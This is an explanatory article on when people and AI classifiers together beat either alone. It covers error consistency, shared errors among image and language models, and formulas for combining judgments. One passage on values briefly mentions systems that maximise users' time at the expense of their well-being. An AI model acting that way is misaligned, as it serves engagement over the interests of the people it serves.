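# Human-AI complementarity and agreement in joint decision-making

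## What does it mean for a person and an AI to complement each other?

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system judging the same cases are more accurate together than the better of the two would be alone. The question comes up wherever an AI system gives advice and a person makes the final decision, as in medical diagnosis, lending and the courts. Researchers in computer science, psychology, medicine and philosophy have studied complementarity, and many call it synergy.

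A radiologist and an image-recognition program might look at the same knee scans and decide whether each one shows a tear. Both are classifiers, meaning people or machines that assign each case to one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier's accuracy is the share of cases it gets right. To measure it, someone has to establish the true answers by other means, such as surgery or a panel of experts. Many classifiers also attach a confidence to each answer, which is a probability that the answer is right. Confidence has good calibration when it matches the share of answers that are right over many cases, so that 70 percent of the answers given with 70 percent confidence are right. Calibration alone does not separate right answers from wrong ones. A program with 85 percent accuracy could attach 85 percent confidence to every scan and be perfectly calibrated, but the radiologist could not use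 those confidences to tell which scans it had misread.

Now suppose that the radiologist alone is right on 80 percent of scans, the program alone on 85, and the radiologist with the program's advice on 83. This is augmentation, which means that the human with AI help is more accurate than the human alone, however accurate the AI is alone. It is not complementarity, because the hospital would have made fewer mistakes by letting the program decide every scan. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) makes this distinction in a review of experiments, and the pooled results in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) show augmentation on average but not complementarity. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) points out that a person with a more accurate adviser can achieve augmentation by always following the advice, and then it is hard to see why the person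 is there, unless law or ethics requires one.

Complementarity is a demanding but relative standard. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that a human and an AI that both perform poorly can meet it by doing somewhat better together. A radiologist with 55 percent accuracy and a program with 58 percent would qualify if they reached 60 percent as a team, but no hospital should want a team that inaccurate. They also stress that measuring complementarity requires the true answers, so it describes past cases. The radiologist cannot use it to decide whether to trust the program or their own judgment about the current scan.

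### Three ways of joining two judgments

A formula can combine the person's and the AI's answers, often with their confidences, into a joint answer, for example by averaging two probabilities. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) discuss even simpler rules, which report a disease only if both the person and the AI see it, or if either does. Requiring both can help when the disease is rare, because it reduces false alarms, while accepting either can help when the disease is common.

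Another arrangement is deferral, in which a rule assigns each case to either the human or the AI. The program might handle every scan on which its confidence is above 95 percent and pass the rest to the radiologist. Only one party's judgment counts for each scan, and the radiologist may never look at the scans the program handles.

Alternatively, the person sees the AI's advice and then decides. How the person uses the advice is called reliance, and it causes much of the difficulty because the person must now combine the two judgments mentally. Steyvers and Kumar suggest comparing the decisions people make with advice to a statistical combination of their unaided answers and the AI's. If the statistical combination achieves complementarity and the people do not, the potential was there but poor reliance kept them from achieving it. The potential may also never have existed, because one party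 was much better and the two made largely the same mistakes, in which case even ideal reliance would not have helped.

### Two worlds with the same accuracies

The potential for complementarity depends on which cases each one gets right, which accuracy figures don't show. Suppose the radiologist is right on 80 of 100 scans and the program on 85, with two possible answers for each scan. They could make mostly the same mistakes or err on entirely different scans.

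| | World A: independent errors | World B: overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 78 |
| Only the human right | 12 | 2 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 13 |
| Human's total | 80 | 80 |
| AI's total | 85 | 85 |
| Perfect chooser | 97 | 87 |

In World A the program is equally accurate on the scans the radiologist gets right and the ones she gets wrong, so both are right on 85 percent of the 80 scans she gets right, which is 68. In World B the scans that are hard for her are mostly hard for the program too, and 13 of its 15 errors are on scans she also misreads.

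The last row shows the result for a perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever at least one party has given it. This chooser would reach 97 in World A, twelve more than the program alone, but only 87 in World B. Real tasks can look much like World B. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), an experiment on helping people judge when to follow an AI, teams beat both parties by only about 3 to 4 percent, which the paper attributes to the small number of cases that just one party could handle correctly. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly reports that, in forecasting, current models do not naturally have the pattern of errors that complementarity requires, and that prompting them to err differently from people had limited effect.

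No team chooses perfectly, so it matters how often a team must choose correctly to beat the program. With only two possible answers, the radiologist and the program agree whenever both are wrong, so the team has no sign of the error. They disagree on 29 scans in World A (12 plus 17) and on 9 in World B (2 plus 7). A team that accepts every shared answer gets 68 scans right in World A before settling any disagreements. To beat the program's 85, it must then side with the right party in at least 18 of the 29 disagreements, or 62 percent. In World B it starts from 78 and must be right in at least 8 of 9, or 89 percent. Different errors therefore raise the best score the team could reach and lower the share of disagreements it must settle correctly to beat the program. They are not sufficient, though, because a team that settled disagreements by tossing a coin would average 82.5 in either world,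 which is worse than the program alone.

The same arithmetic looks more familiar if we start with the program's answers and let the radiologist overrule them. Each correct override adds one correct answer and each wrong one takes one away, so the team beats the program exactly when more of her overrides are right than wrong. Campagner and colleagues prove this in general for cases where the AI is more accurate than the person and the team keeps any answer the two share. The odds are against the radiologist from the start. When she and the program disagree in World B, the program is right seven times out of nine. She has to choose carefully when to overrule it, but she doesn't have to settle every dispute correctly. In World A, ten overrides, six of them right, would bring the team to 87 correct answers.

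Campagner and colleagues then looked for this pattern in seven clinical studies in which doctors judged a case alone, saw an AI's answer and gave a final decision. They found complementarity in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors' overrides failed the test. One of those four, with 12 radiologists, 120 knee scans and a simulated AI, is close to the example here. In a study of spinal X-rays, by contrast, doctors did not always keep the answers they shared with the AI. The orthopaedists abandoned correct shared answers more often than they corrected shared mistakes, but accuracy still rose by 9 percent because they resolved their disagreements with the AI so well. That result comes from seven doctors and twelve images, which is too few to rely on heavily.

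People disagree over whether complementarity is achievable partly because they use different benchmarks. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) requires the team to beat the perfect chooser, not just the better party. By that definition, a team scoring 96 in World A would fail, and so would any method that only picks one of the two answers, since it can at best equal the perfect chooser. A team can beat the perfect chooser on numerical estimates by combining them. If one party says 40, the other says 60 and the truth is 50, the average is better than either estimate. The usual definition, which only requires the team to beat the better party's total, fits the practical choice better, because a hospital deciding whether to keep a radiologist in the loop could use the program alone but has no access to a perfect chooser.

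### Three senses of agreement

Writers on this subject use "agreement" to mean at least three things, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

One way two classifiers can agree is by giving the same answer. The radiologist and the program do so on 71 scans in World A and on 91 in World B. Much of this agreement is a by-product of accuracy, because on a two-option question everyone who is right gives the same answer. If two classifiers are each right on 98 scans out of 100 and never err on the same one, they agree on 96 scans and share no mistakes. The pair in World A agrees far less often but shares three mistakes.

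A person and an AI may also agree in their errors, by going wrong on the same cases or in the same way. This error agreement is the kind that matters for complementarity. It too needs a correction for accuracy, since two weak classifiers will often be wrong together by chance. The three shared errors in World A are no more than chance would produce, while the thirteen in World B are far more. Researchers commonly use a statistic called Cohen's kappa to compare the observed agreement with chance. When there are more than two categories, it also matters whether both choose the same wrong one.

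Or they may hold the same values, meaning that the AI's goals and priorities fit those of the people it serves. Steyvers and Kumar treat this as a separate problem from accuracy, and mention systems that maximise the time users spend at the expense of their well-being. Such a system could predict a user's clicks almost perfectly, including those made in lapses of judgment, without serving any goal the user would endorse. Conversely, a colleague who shares all of the radiologist's aims can still misread a scan that she reads correctly. The table of Worlds A and B therefore does not measure values, and a low overlap of errors is not in itself a sign that an AI has different goals.

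### Where the idea came from

The idea goes back at least to a theorem about voting from 1785, by the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet. Suppose a group decides a two-option question by majority, each member is right with the same probability, above one half, and the members' errors are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. For example, if three such jurors are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. But when a radiologist and a program disagree, the vote is a tie, so the pair needs some further sign of who is right.

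The independence assumption has attracted the most criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even voters who never speak to one another share evidence, concepts and circumstances, which usually push their errors in the same direction. Similarly, a blurred scan can mislead both a radiologist and a program, even if neither has seen the other's answer.

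*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces comparisons of human judgment and formulas to a parole study of the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois zero or one on each of 21 factors and added up the scores. He then compared his predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists. One psychiatrist was right about 85 percent of the men he thought unlikely to violate parole and 30 percent of those he thought likely to. The other was right about 80 percent and 51 percent. For Burgess's method, the corresponding figures were 86 percent and 51 percent, and it gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

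The psychologist Paul Meehl collected this and other comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether a statistical rule or an expert predicts better when both have the same data and a short list of possible outcomes. He concluded that the rule is never worse, and later work has mostly supported him. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formal methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Recht argues that the terms of the comparison nearly guarantee this result, because when both sides have the same data and are judged only on averages, the best prediction for any group of cases with identical data is a statistical function of those data.

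Experts therefore have their best chance of beating the formula when they know something it leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg would be right to overrule the formula. Meehl accepted that experts notice such things, but replied that someone should count how often their exceptions turn out right. The same count of good and bad overrides determines whether a team beats its AI. His finding that the formula usually predicts better than the expert therefore does not rule out complementarity. In World A, the program does better than the radiologist, but there are still 12 scans that only the radiologist gets right.

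From the 1990s, computer scientists worked on the same problem in groups made up only of machines. They built ensembles, in which a voting rule or formula combines the answers of several classifiers, and they made the members differ on purpose, for example by training each new one mainly on cases that earlier ones had got wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, set out the same four-way table of right and wrong answers that Worlds A and B use, and compared ten measures of how much the members of a group differ. Their results raised doubts about how useful such measures are for building accurate groups. One of their examples shows why. If two of three classifiers are always right and the third is always wrong, the majority is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with another that is always wrong makes the majority always wrong,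 yet one of the ten measures gives both groups the maximum diversity score.

The standard that a person and an AI together should outperform either one alone became common only around 2020. Earlier experiments had found that an AI's explanations improved a team's accuracy, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that the AI alone in those experiments outperformed both the human and the best team. Its own study, with more than 1,500 participants, instead used the standard of "complementary team performance", in which the team is more accurate than either member alone.

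## How alike are the mistakes of people and machines?

Worlds A and B have the same accuracies, so we need another measure to tell them apart. The most common is error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced to compare people with image-recognition programs. It applies Cohen's kappa to whether each of two classifiers is right or wrong on each case.

The calculation starts with the observed overlap, which is the share of cases that both get right or both get wrong. The next step is to work out how much overlap two independent classifiers with the same accuracies would have by chance. If the accuracies are *a* and *b*, the formulas are:

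expected overlap = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

For the radiologist and the program, the expected overlap is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 0.71. In World A the observed overlap is also 0.71 (68 scans both get right and 3 both get wrong), so error consistency is 0. In World B the observed overlap is 0.91, so error consistency is 0.20 / 0.29, or 0.69. Scores below zero mean two classifiers share fewer errors than expected by chance. If the radiologist and the program never misread the same scan, their error consistency would be −0.21.

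That last case is the best one for a team, since a perfect chooser would then get every scan right. More generally, the share of cases that both get wrong equals (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) plus half the error consistency times (1 − expected overlap). At these accuracies, the perfect chooser gets about 1.5 more scans in 100 wrong for each additional 0.1 of error consistency. Going from 0 to 0.69 adds ten wrong scans per 100, which is the difference between World A's 97 and World B's 87.

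Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) offer a more intuitive reading of the score in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. In their model, one classifier copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of the cases and is independent on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, their error consistency is exactly the share of copied results, so copying on 30 percent of cases would produce a score of 0.3. If their accuracies differ, the share also depends on who copies whom. The score in World B is what we would expect if the program copied the radiologist on about 63 percent of scans, or if the radiologist copied the program on 78 percent.

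Unequal accuracies also cap the score. The program reads five more scans correctly than the radiologist does, so their results must differ on at least five scans and the observed overlap cannot exceed 0.95. Their error consistency can therefore be at most 0.24 / 0.29, or 0.83. The cap falls quickly as the accuracies move apart. For a person at 90 percent and a program at 50 percent it is 0.20, and a classifier that makes no errors scores 0 with everyone else. A low score can mean that two classifiers err on different cases, or just that one of them errs much more often. Comparing the scores of two pairs is safe only when the accuracies within each pair are similar.

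### Which wrong answer?

Error consistency does not reflect which wrong answers a system gives. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) describe two hypothetical systems with almost the same accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats while the other mistakes them for books. Most people would find the first mistake easier to understand, but error consistency would not distinguish between the two.

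Their first remedy, misclassification agreement, is Cohen's kappa for whether two classifiers choose the same wrong category, calculated only on the cases that both get wrong. Suppose a person and a machine both misclassify the same 30 photographs, and each answers "cat", "dog" and "book" ten times. By chance, they would give the same answer on a third of them. If they give the same answer on 20, misclassification agreement is (0.67 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.5. Xu and colleagues compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students may fail the same question only because they found it hard, but if they keep choosing the same wrong option, they may share a misunderstanding.

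Misclassification agreement is useless when there are only two options, because two classifiers that are both wrong must have given the same answer. Its value is then 1, or undefined if all the shared errors are of one kind. Much of the medical research on human-AI teams uses two-option questions, so it can't benefit from this measure.

When a task has more than two possible answers, measuring whether two classifiers give the same wrong answer is useful to a team as well as to a psychologist. If they make the same mistake, nobody has a reason to look again, whereas different wrong answers show that there is a problem, and someone can call for another test.

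Class-level error similarity, the second remedy, compares the kinds of mistakes that two classifiers make without matching them case by case. For each true category, it works out how each classifier's errors divide among the wrong categories. It then measures the distance between the two distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. It averages these distances, giving more weight to categories with more errors, and converts the average *D* into a similarity, 1 / (1 + *D*). Suppose a person mislabels ten bears, eight as cats and two as books, and a machine mislabels ten, two as cats and eight as books. The distance is about 0.28 and the similarity about 0.78, leaving aside a small smoothing adjustment. The scale effectively runs from 0.5 to 1, so 0.78 is only slightly above its midpoint.

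This measure needs only a table of how often each category was mistaken for each other category, so researchers can apply it to old studies that published nothing more detailed. But they cannot use it to tell whether two classifiers would work well together. A person and a machine might each mistake ten bears for cats and have a perfect similarity of 1, even if none of the bears were the same and each could have corrected the other's every mistake.

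### Noise, hard cases and faulty answer keys

All three measures depend on errors, and good classifiers make few. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers with a true error consistency of 0.5 and found that, even with 400 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval was about 0.2 wide. It was wider for classifiers that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They recommend at least 1,000 cases, on a task where accuracy is around 75 percent and certainly not above 90. If World B were a sample of 100 scans, the usual large-sample formula would give its score of 0.69 an interval from about 0.50 to 0.88. Clinical studies of the size described earlier, with 120 knee scans or twelve images of the spine, are too small to measure precisely how far doctors and programs share their errors.

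Hard cases are a bigger problem, and more data will not solve it. The formula for expected overlap treats every case as equally difficult. Suppose 50 of the radiologist's scans are sharp and 50 are blurred, and she and the program both read every sharp one correctly. On the blurred ones, she is right 60 percent of the time and the program 70 percent, and their errors are independent. Their overall accuracies are still 80 and 85 percent, but they now share six errors instead of three, and error consistency rises to 0.21. If instead all the errors fall on 25 misleading scans, of which she gets 5 right and the program 10, independent errors within that group raise error consistency to 0.62, close to World B's.

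A hospital that wants to combine human and machine judgments has little reason to care why they make the same mistakes, because neither can correct an error they share. The cause does matter to anyone who takes a high agreement score as evidence that two classifiers work in the same way.

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues compared error consistency with misclassification agreement for many pairs of people and machines on 14 sets of distorted images. Within each set, pairs with higher error consistency tended to have higher misclassification agreement too, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.73. When they pooled all the sets, the correlation turned negative, at −0.23. On heavily distorted images, most classifiers fail on the same pictures but give different wrong answers. On easy images, they make few errors, but those errors are often alike. The pooled correlation therefore reflects the mix of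 easy and hard images more than it reflects the classifiers.

Wrong labels in the test data have a similar effect. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, cite an estimate that about 6 percent of the labels in ImageNet are plainly wrong. ImageNet is the collection of photographs that researchers most often use to train and test image classifiers. When two classifiers both identify a mislabelled picture correctly, they are counted as sharing an error, and even as choosing the same wrong category. As classifiers improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

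Finally, a machine's error consistency with people should be compared with the consistency between people, not with a perfect score of 1. In the 2020 study, pairs of people averaged 0.331 on one set of images. If a machine scored 0.33 with people on those images, its errors would be about as similar to theirs as their errors are to each other's.

### People and image classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues used the responses of ten people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. The pictures were 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. For the cue conflict images, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the shape. The machines were 16 convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of image classifier, and CORnet-S,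 a network modelled on the primate visual system.

On the cue conflict images, people scored 0.331 with each other, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 0.068 with people. CORnet-S scored about the same with people, at 0.066, but 0.711 with ResNet-50. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored slightly higher with people than either, at 0.080. On all three kinds of picture, the networks resembled one another more than people resembled one another, and the highest score of all, 0.793, was between two networks of quite different design. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

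The cap on error consistency weakens this conclusion. Their supplementary material gives the accuracies, from which the highest possible scores follow:

| Images | People's average accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |

ResNet-50 scored 0.068 with people on the cue conflict images, more than half of the highest score it could have had. Two people with accuracies of 76 and 82 percent could have scored as much as 0.82 with each other. ResNet-50's score implies that people were right on roughly 90 percent of the images it got right, compared with 78 percent of all the images. The study reports scores near zero between people and networks on cue conflict images and line drawings, the two sets where the scores could hardly have been far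 from zero.

The networks mostly went by texture on these images and got most of them wrong, so their accuracy alone shows that they behaved differently from people. The ordinary photographs in the same study are a fairer test, because people and networks were each right on about 96 percent of them. Geirhos and colleagues found a difference there too, but they had only two human observers and very few errors to compare.

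In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 image classifiers with 90 people, who made 85,120 judgments on 17 sets of altered images. Some of the models had learned from hundreds of millions of pictures instead of about one million. The best models now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue conflict images and blurred images), more accurate models made errors more like people's. On sketches, a few models had higher error consistency with people than with standard networks for the first time. One was CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pictures paired with text from the web. On the other twelve sets, the gap in error consistency remained large, and better models were no closer to people than worse ones.

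The cap may also explain part of this split. On the five sets where the gap narrowed, people were still more accurate than the models, so a better model came closer to people's accuracy and could score higher. On the other twelve, models had already overtaken people, so further improvement widened the difference in accuracy. The model Noisy Student was much more accurate than people overall and had poor error consistency with them, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

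The 2021 study also helps explain why machines make such similar mistakes. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two networks of different design, had error consistencies between 0.56 and 0.74 on five sets of images when both were trained on ImageNet. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on versions of its photographs restyled as paintings, scored between 0.09 and 0.67, lower than the first pair on every set. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks pick up the same shortcuts from the same pictures, whatever their design. This suggests that training data matters more than design when choosing a second program to check the first.

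Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data and added the confidence intervals that the original lacked. People were still more consistent with each other than with the models. But each model's interval overlapped its neighbours' in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between models could be noise. They found the same problem on Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely image models resemble the brain and human behaviour. CLIP came first for error consistency with people, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. The gap between people and models is statistically solid, but part of it reflects differences in accuracy. Klein and colleagues point out that pairs of people have more similar accuracies than person-model pairs, so they should be expected to score higher from the start.

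### Errors and inner workings

People's internal processing is hard to observe, so it would be useful to know whether similar errors are a sign of similar processing. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues tested this on pairs of models by comparing the three error measures with centred kernel alignment, a common measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs internally. They used the 14 sets of distorted images, a collection of especially hard photographs and two collections of cooking videos.

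Within each collection, pairs of models with similar errors tended to have similar internal representations. The correlation with internal similarity ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 for error consistency, from 0.08 to 0.89 for misclassification agreement and from 0.08 to 0.87 for class-level error similarity. The lowest figure for misclassification agreement came from a set on which the models were 98 percent accurate and so had almost no shared errors. The correlation varied least for error consistency, but that measure largely failed to show that the Inception network differed from the other convolutional networks on the difficult photographs. Both the internal measure and misclassification agreement showed this difference.

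These correlations are fairly strong, but all of them are between machines. The researchers had no recordings of human brain activity to compare, and they say further work is needed before error measures can stand in for internal ones for people. Unlike two image classifiers that learn from the same photographs, a person and a classifier don't have much in common, and could well reach the same wrong answer in different ways.

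### Matching the images by difficulty

Most earlier comparisons either pooled strong and weak distortions or compared them by settings that have no common meaning, such as the width of a blur and the amount of added noise. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) puts distortions on one scale, by how much harder they make images for people. For each type and strength of distortion, the researchers measured how far people's accuracy fell below their accuracy on undistorted images, relative to how much accuracy on undistorted images varied. A statistical model then sorted the results into four groups: images about as easy as the originals, moderately distorted images, severely distorted images, and images on which people did no better than guessing. The researchers excluded the last group, reasoning that a machine can't be expected to share a pattern of errors with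 people if people don't share one with each other.

Difficulty shaped human errors more than the type of distortion did. People tended to make similar mistakes on two moderately distorted sets, even when one was blurred and the other noisy, while weak and strong versions of the same distortion often produced quite different mistakes. One kind of agreement could also be high while the other was low. On very low-contrast images, people agreed strongly about which pictures they could recognise but hardly at all in their wrong answers for the rest.

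Xu, Dickens and colleagues then tested 31 models of three kinds. Convolutional networks build up their answer from small patches of the image, vision transformers can relate distant parts of it from the start, and vision-language models learn from images together with text. The researchers averaged each model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by people's agreement with each other. On moderately distorted images, vision-language models and convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did. On severely distorted images, vision-language models and vision transformers were about level, and both agreed with people more than convolutional networks, whose agreement nearly vanished. (The paper's introduction reverses the order of transformers and convolutional networks, but its abstract, results and discussion all give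 the order reported here.) Low accuracy does not explain the transformers' weaker agreement with people on moderately distorted images, since they were often the most accurate models on clear images.

No model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other, although several came close in misclassification agreement on moderately distorted images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues take this to mean that people and current models still see in significantly different ways. That is plausible, but sorting images by how hard they are for people does not give people and models the same accuracy. Under severe blur, for example, people often did better than the models, which limits how high those models' agreement scores could be. The models' designs were also published by 2022, so the study does not show how the general-purpose systems of 2026 would compare.

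The image recognition studies also rely heavily on one set of human responses. Both papers by Xu's groups and the reanalysis by Klein and colleagues use the 2021 collection, which includes responses that the 2020 study used. These are therefore several analyses of largely the same observers, not independent confirmations. The observers saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, to keep the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass. Radiologists look for much longer and know a good deal about the patient, so their errors may overlap with a program's to a quite different degree.

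Even taken at face value, the gap helps a team less than talk of different strategies might suggest. Klein and colleagues put the difference in error consistency at roughly 0.2 in the 2021 data. Suppose a person can work with either another person or a machine, and all three are right 75 percent of the time. If error consistency is 0.2 lower with the machine, that pair shares just under 4 fewer errors in every 100 cases. Someone who always picked the correct answer when the two differed would gain the same number of correct answers. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the 0.2 comes from unequal accuracies. The gain is real, but an ordinary number of bad choices between the two answers could cancel it.

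### Language models

For language models, the best evidence is about how much they share errors with one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face. On HELM, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. The two results are closer after correcting for random guessing in the way that kappa does, at 0.40 for HELM and 0.34 for Hugging Face.

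Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. One pair with no publicly known connection, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions they both missed. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. They estimated that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their wrong answers about 14 percentage points more often than two average models on HELM, and about 5 points more often on Hugging Face. Goel and colleagues independently found the same tendency with a different measure.

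This could mean that language models are converging on the same misconceptions as they improve, but there are more mundane explanations. A strong model's remaining errors are mostly on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially tempting, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a near miss from a wild guess. Some of the shared errors may also be correct answers marked wrong by a faulty answer key, which would account for a larger share of an accurate model's errors than of a weak one's. The models in the study are also old by the standards of late 2026, and even the "latest" ones in its hiring experiment date from 2024.

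Shared errors matter whatever their cause. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to mark the answers of others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a language model to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were random and unrelated, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, but anyone the models misjudged had little chance of finding a firm that judged them differently.

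In this simulation, however, firms hired the best applicants when each used one of the latest models. These models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

Direct comparisons between language models and people are harder to find. Kim and colleagues mention work by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. This suggests that people offer variety that a second language model does not, but creative tasks have no right answers, so the result cannot show who would catch whose mistakes. The forecasting finding mentioned earlier is less encouraging, because it indicates that current models do not naturally err in the pattern that complementarity requires.

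Kim and colleagues rated 450 pairs of résumés and job descriptions by hand and measured how far each of 20 language models departed from their ratings. The departures were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. The models may share a view of applicants that people do not, but the correlation may also come from errors in the human ratings. If a rater scored a résumé too low for some personal reason, every model would appear to have scored it too high, and their departures would be correlated even if the models had nothing in common. Ratings of the same résumés by a second, independent group of people would show how much of the correlation comes from the models and how much from the raters.

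## When does combining their judgments by formula beat either alone?

A formula that always follows the more accurate party can match that party but never beat it. To beat both, the formula needs some sign of which one to believe in each case, and the most readily available sign is confidence.

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) describes one of the simplest such formulas. The machine gives a probability for each possible answer, and the person picks one answer. For each possible answer, past cases show how often the person makes that pick when that answer is correct. The formula multiplies the machine's probability for each answer by this frequency, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

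Suppose the radiologist reports a tear in 80 percent of torn knees and 20 percent of intact ones. The program puts the probability of a tear at 70 percent, and she reports no tear. The weight for a tear is then 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, and the weight for no tear is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. The combined probability of a tear is 0.14 / 0.38, or 37 percent, so the formula picks her answer. If the program had put the probability at 90 percent, the combined probability would be 69 percent and the formula would pick the program's answer. The two answers tie when the program's probability is 80 percent, so she can overrule the program only when its confidence is lower than her own accuracy.

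The formula's weakness is that it treats her answer as fresh evidence. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that this assumption fails as the machine approaches the best possible classifier. If the program has already extracted everything the scan can reveal, and the radiologist has only the same scan to go on, the right probability of a tear is 70 percent whatever she answers, but the formula still moves it to 37 percent. The 2021 paper partly remedies this by recalibrating the combined probabilities. On heavily distorted photographs, one network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average after calibration. Adding people's answers raised the gap to 8.0 points, and recalibrating the combination cut it to 3.4.

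### A model with correlated scores

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) estimate how much the person's and the AI's judgments depend on each other, rather than assuming they are independent. Their model, which also uses the person's confidence, can be read as an account of how the answers come about.

Each picture belongs to one of 16 categories. The person and the machine each have a score for how well the picture fits each category. These scores vary randomly from picture to picture, but the correct category scores higher on average than the others. The larger this difference is relative to the random variation, the more accurate the person or machine is.

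The two parties' scores for the same category are correlated. If the correlation is positive and a chair looks unusually like an oven to the person, the machine is more likely to give it a high oven score too. Steyvers and colleagues call this the latent correlation. It is related to error consistency, but it applies to the underlying scores, so it also covers cases where both parties are right and one of them nearly chose the wrong category.

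The machine's scores become probabilities for all 16 categories, which the researchers can see, but the person's scores stay hidden. The person usually picks the category with the highest score, with some randomness, and reports low, medium or high confidence depending on how high the chosen category's score is.

The researchers fit the model to pictures whose true categories are known. For a new picture, they calculate which category would best explain the machine's probabilities, the person's answer and the person's confidence together. If the machine's probability is split between car and truck and the person is highly confident that the picture shows a truck, the joint answer will normally be truck.

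Steyvers and colleagues also set a stricter test than the usual one. Almost any second opinion helps a little, so they count a human-machine pair as complementary only if it beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. The test makes sense for a hospital that could buy a second program for much less than a radiologist's salary. But a pair can fail it and still be complementary in the usual sense, which only requires the pair to beat each member alone.

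### How much a second judgment adds

In this model, the accuracy of a pair depends on the number of categories and on a single quantity, *r*, which we can call signal strength. Write *a* for the difference between the average scores of true and false categories, and σ for the random variation in the scores. One classifier working alone has a signal strength of *a*/σ. For two humans with latent correlation ρ:

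r = (a/σ) · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

The formula for two machines is the same, with their own values. For a human and a machine with different abilities:

r = (1/σ) · √((aH² + aM² − 2·aH·aM·ρ) / (1 − ρ²))

A second judgment from an equally able party multiplies the signal by √2, or about 1.41, if the two parties are independent, but adds nothing if their correlation is 1.

Steyvers and colleagues use correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for two humans and 0.71 for two machines, which are close to what they found with their photographs. Applied to the radiologist and the program, with two possible answers for each scan, these give:

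| Who judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One radiologist | 80.0% |
| Two radiologists | 82.5% |
| One program | 85.0% |
| Two programs | 86.9% |
| A radiologist and a program | 87.8% |

The mixed pair wins, though not by much. With a latent correlation of 0.33, the radiologist and the program would share about 5.5 errors in 100 scans, between World A's 3 and World B's 13. A perfect chooser would therefore be right on about 94.5 percent of scans. The formula achieves less than a third of the possible improvement over the program alone. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the calculation uses all of the radiologist's scores, and in practice she would report only an answer and a rough level of confidence.

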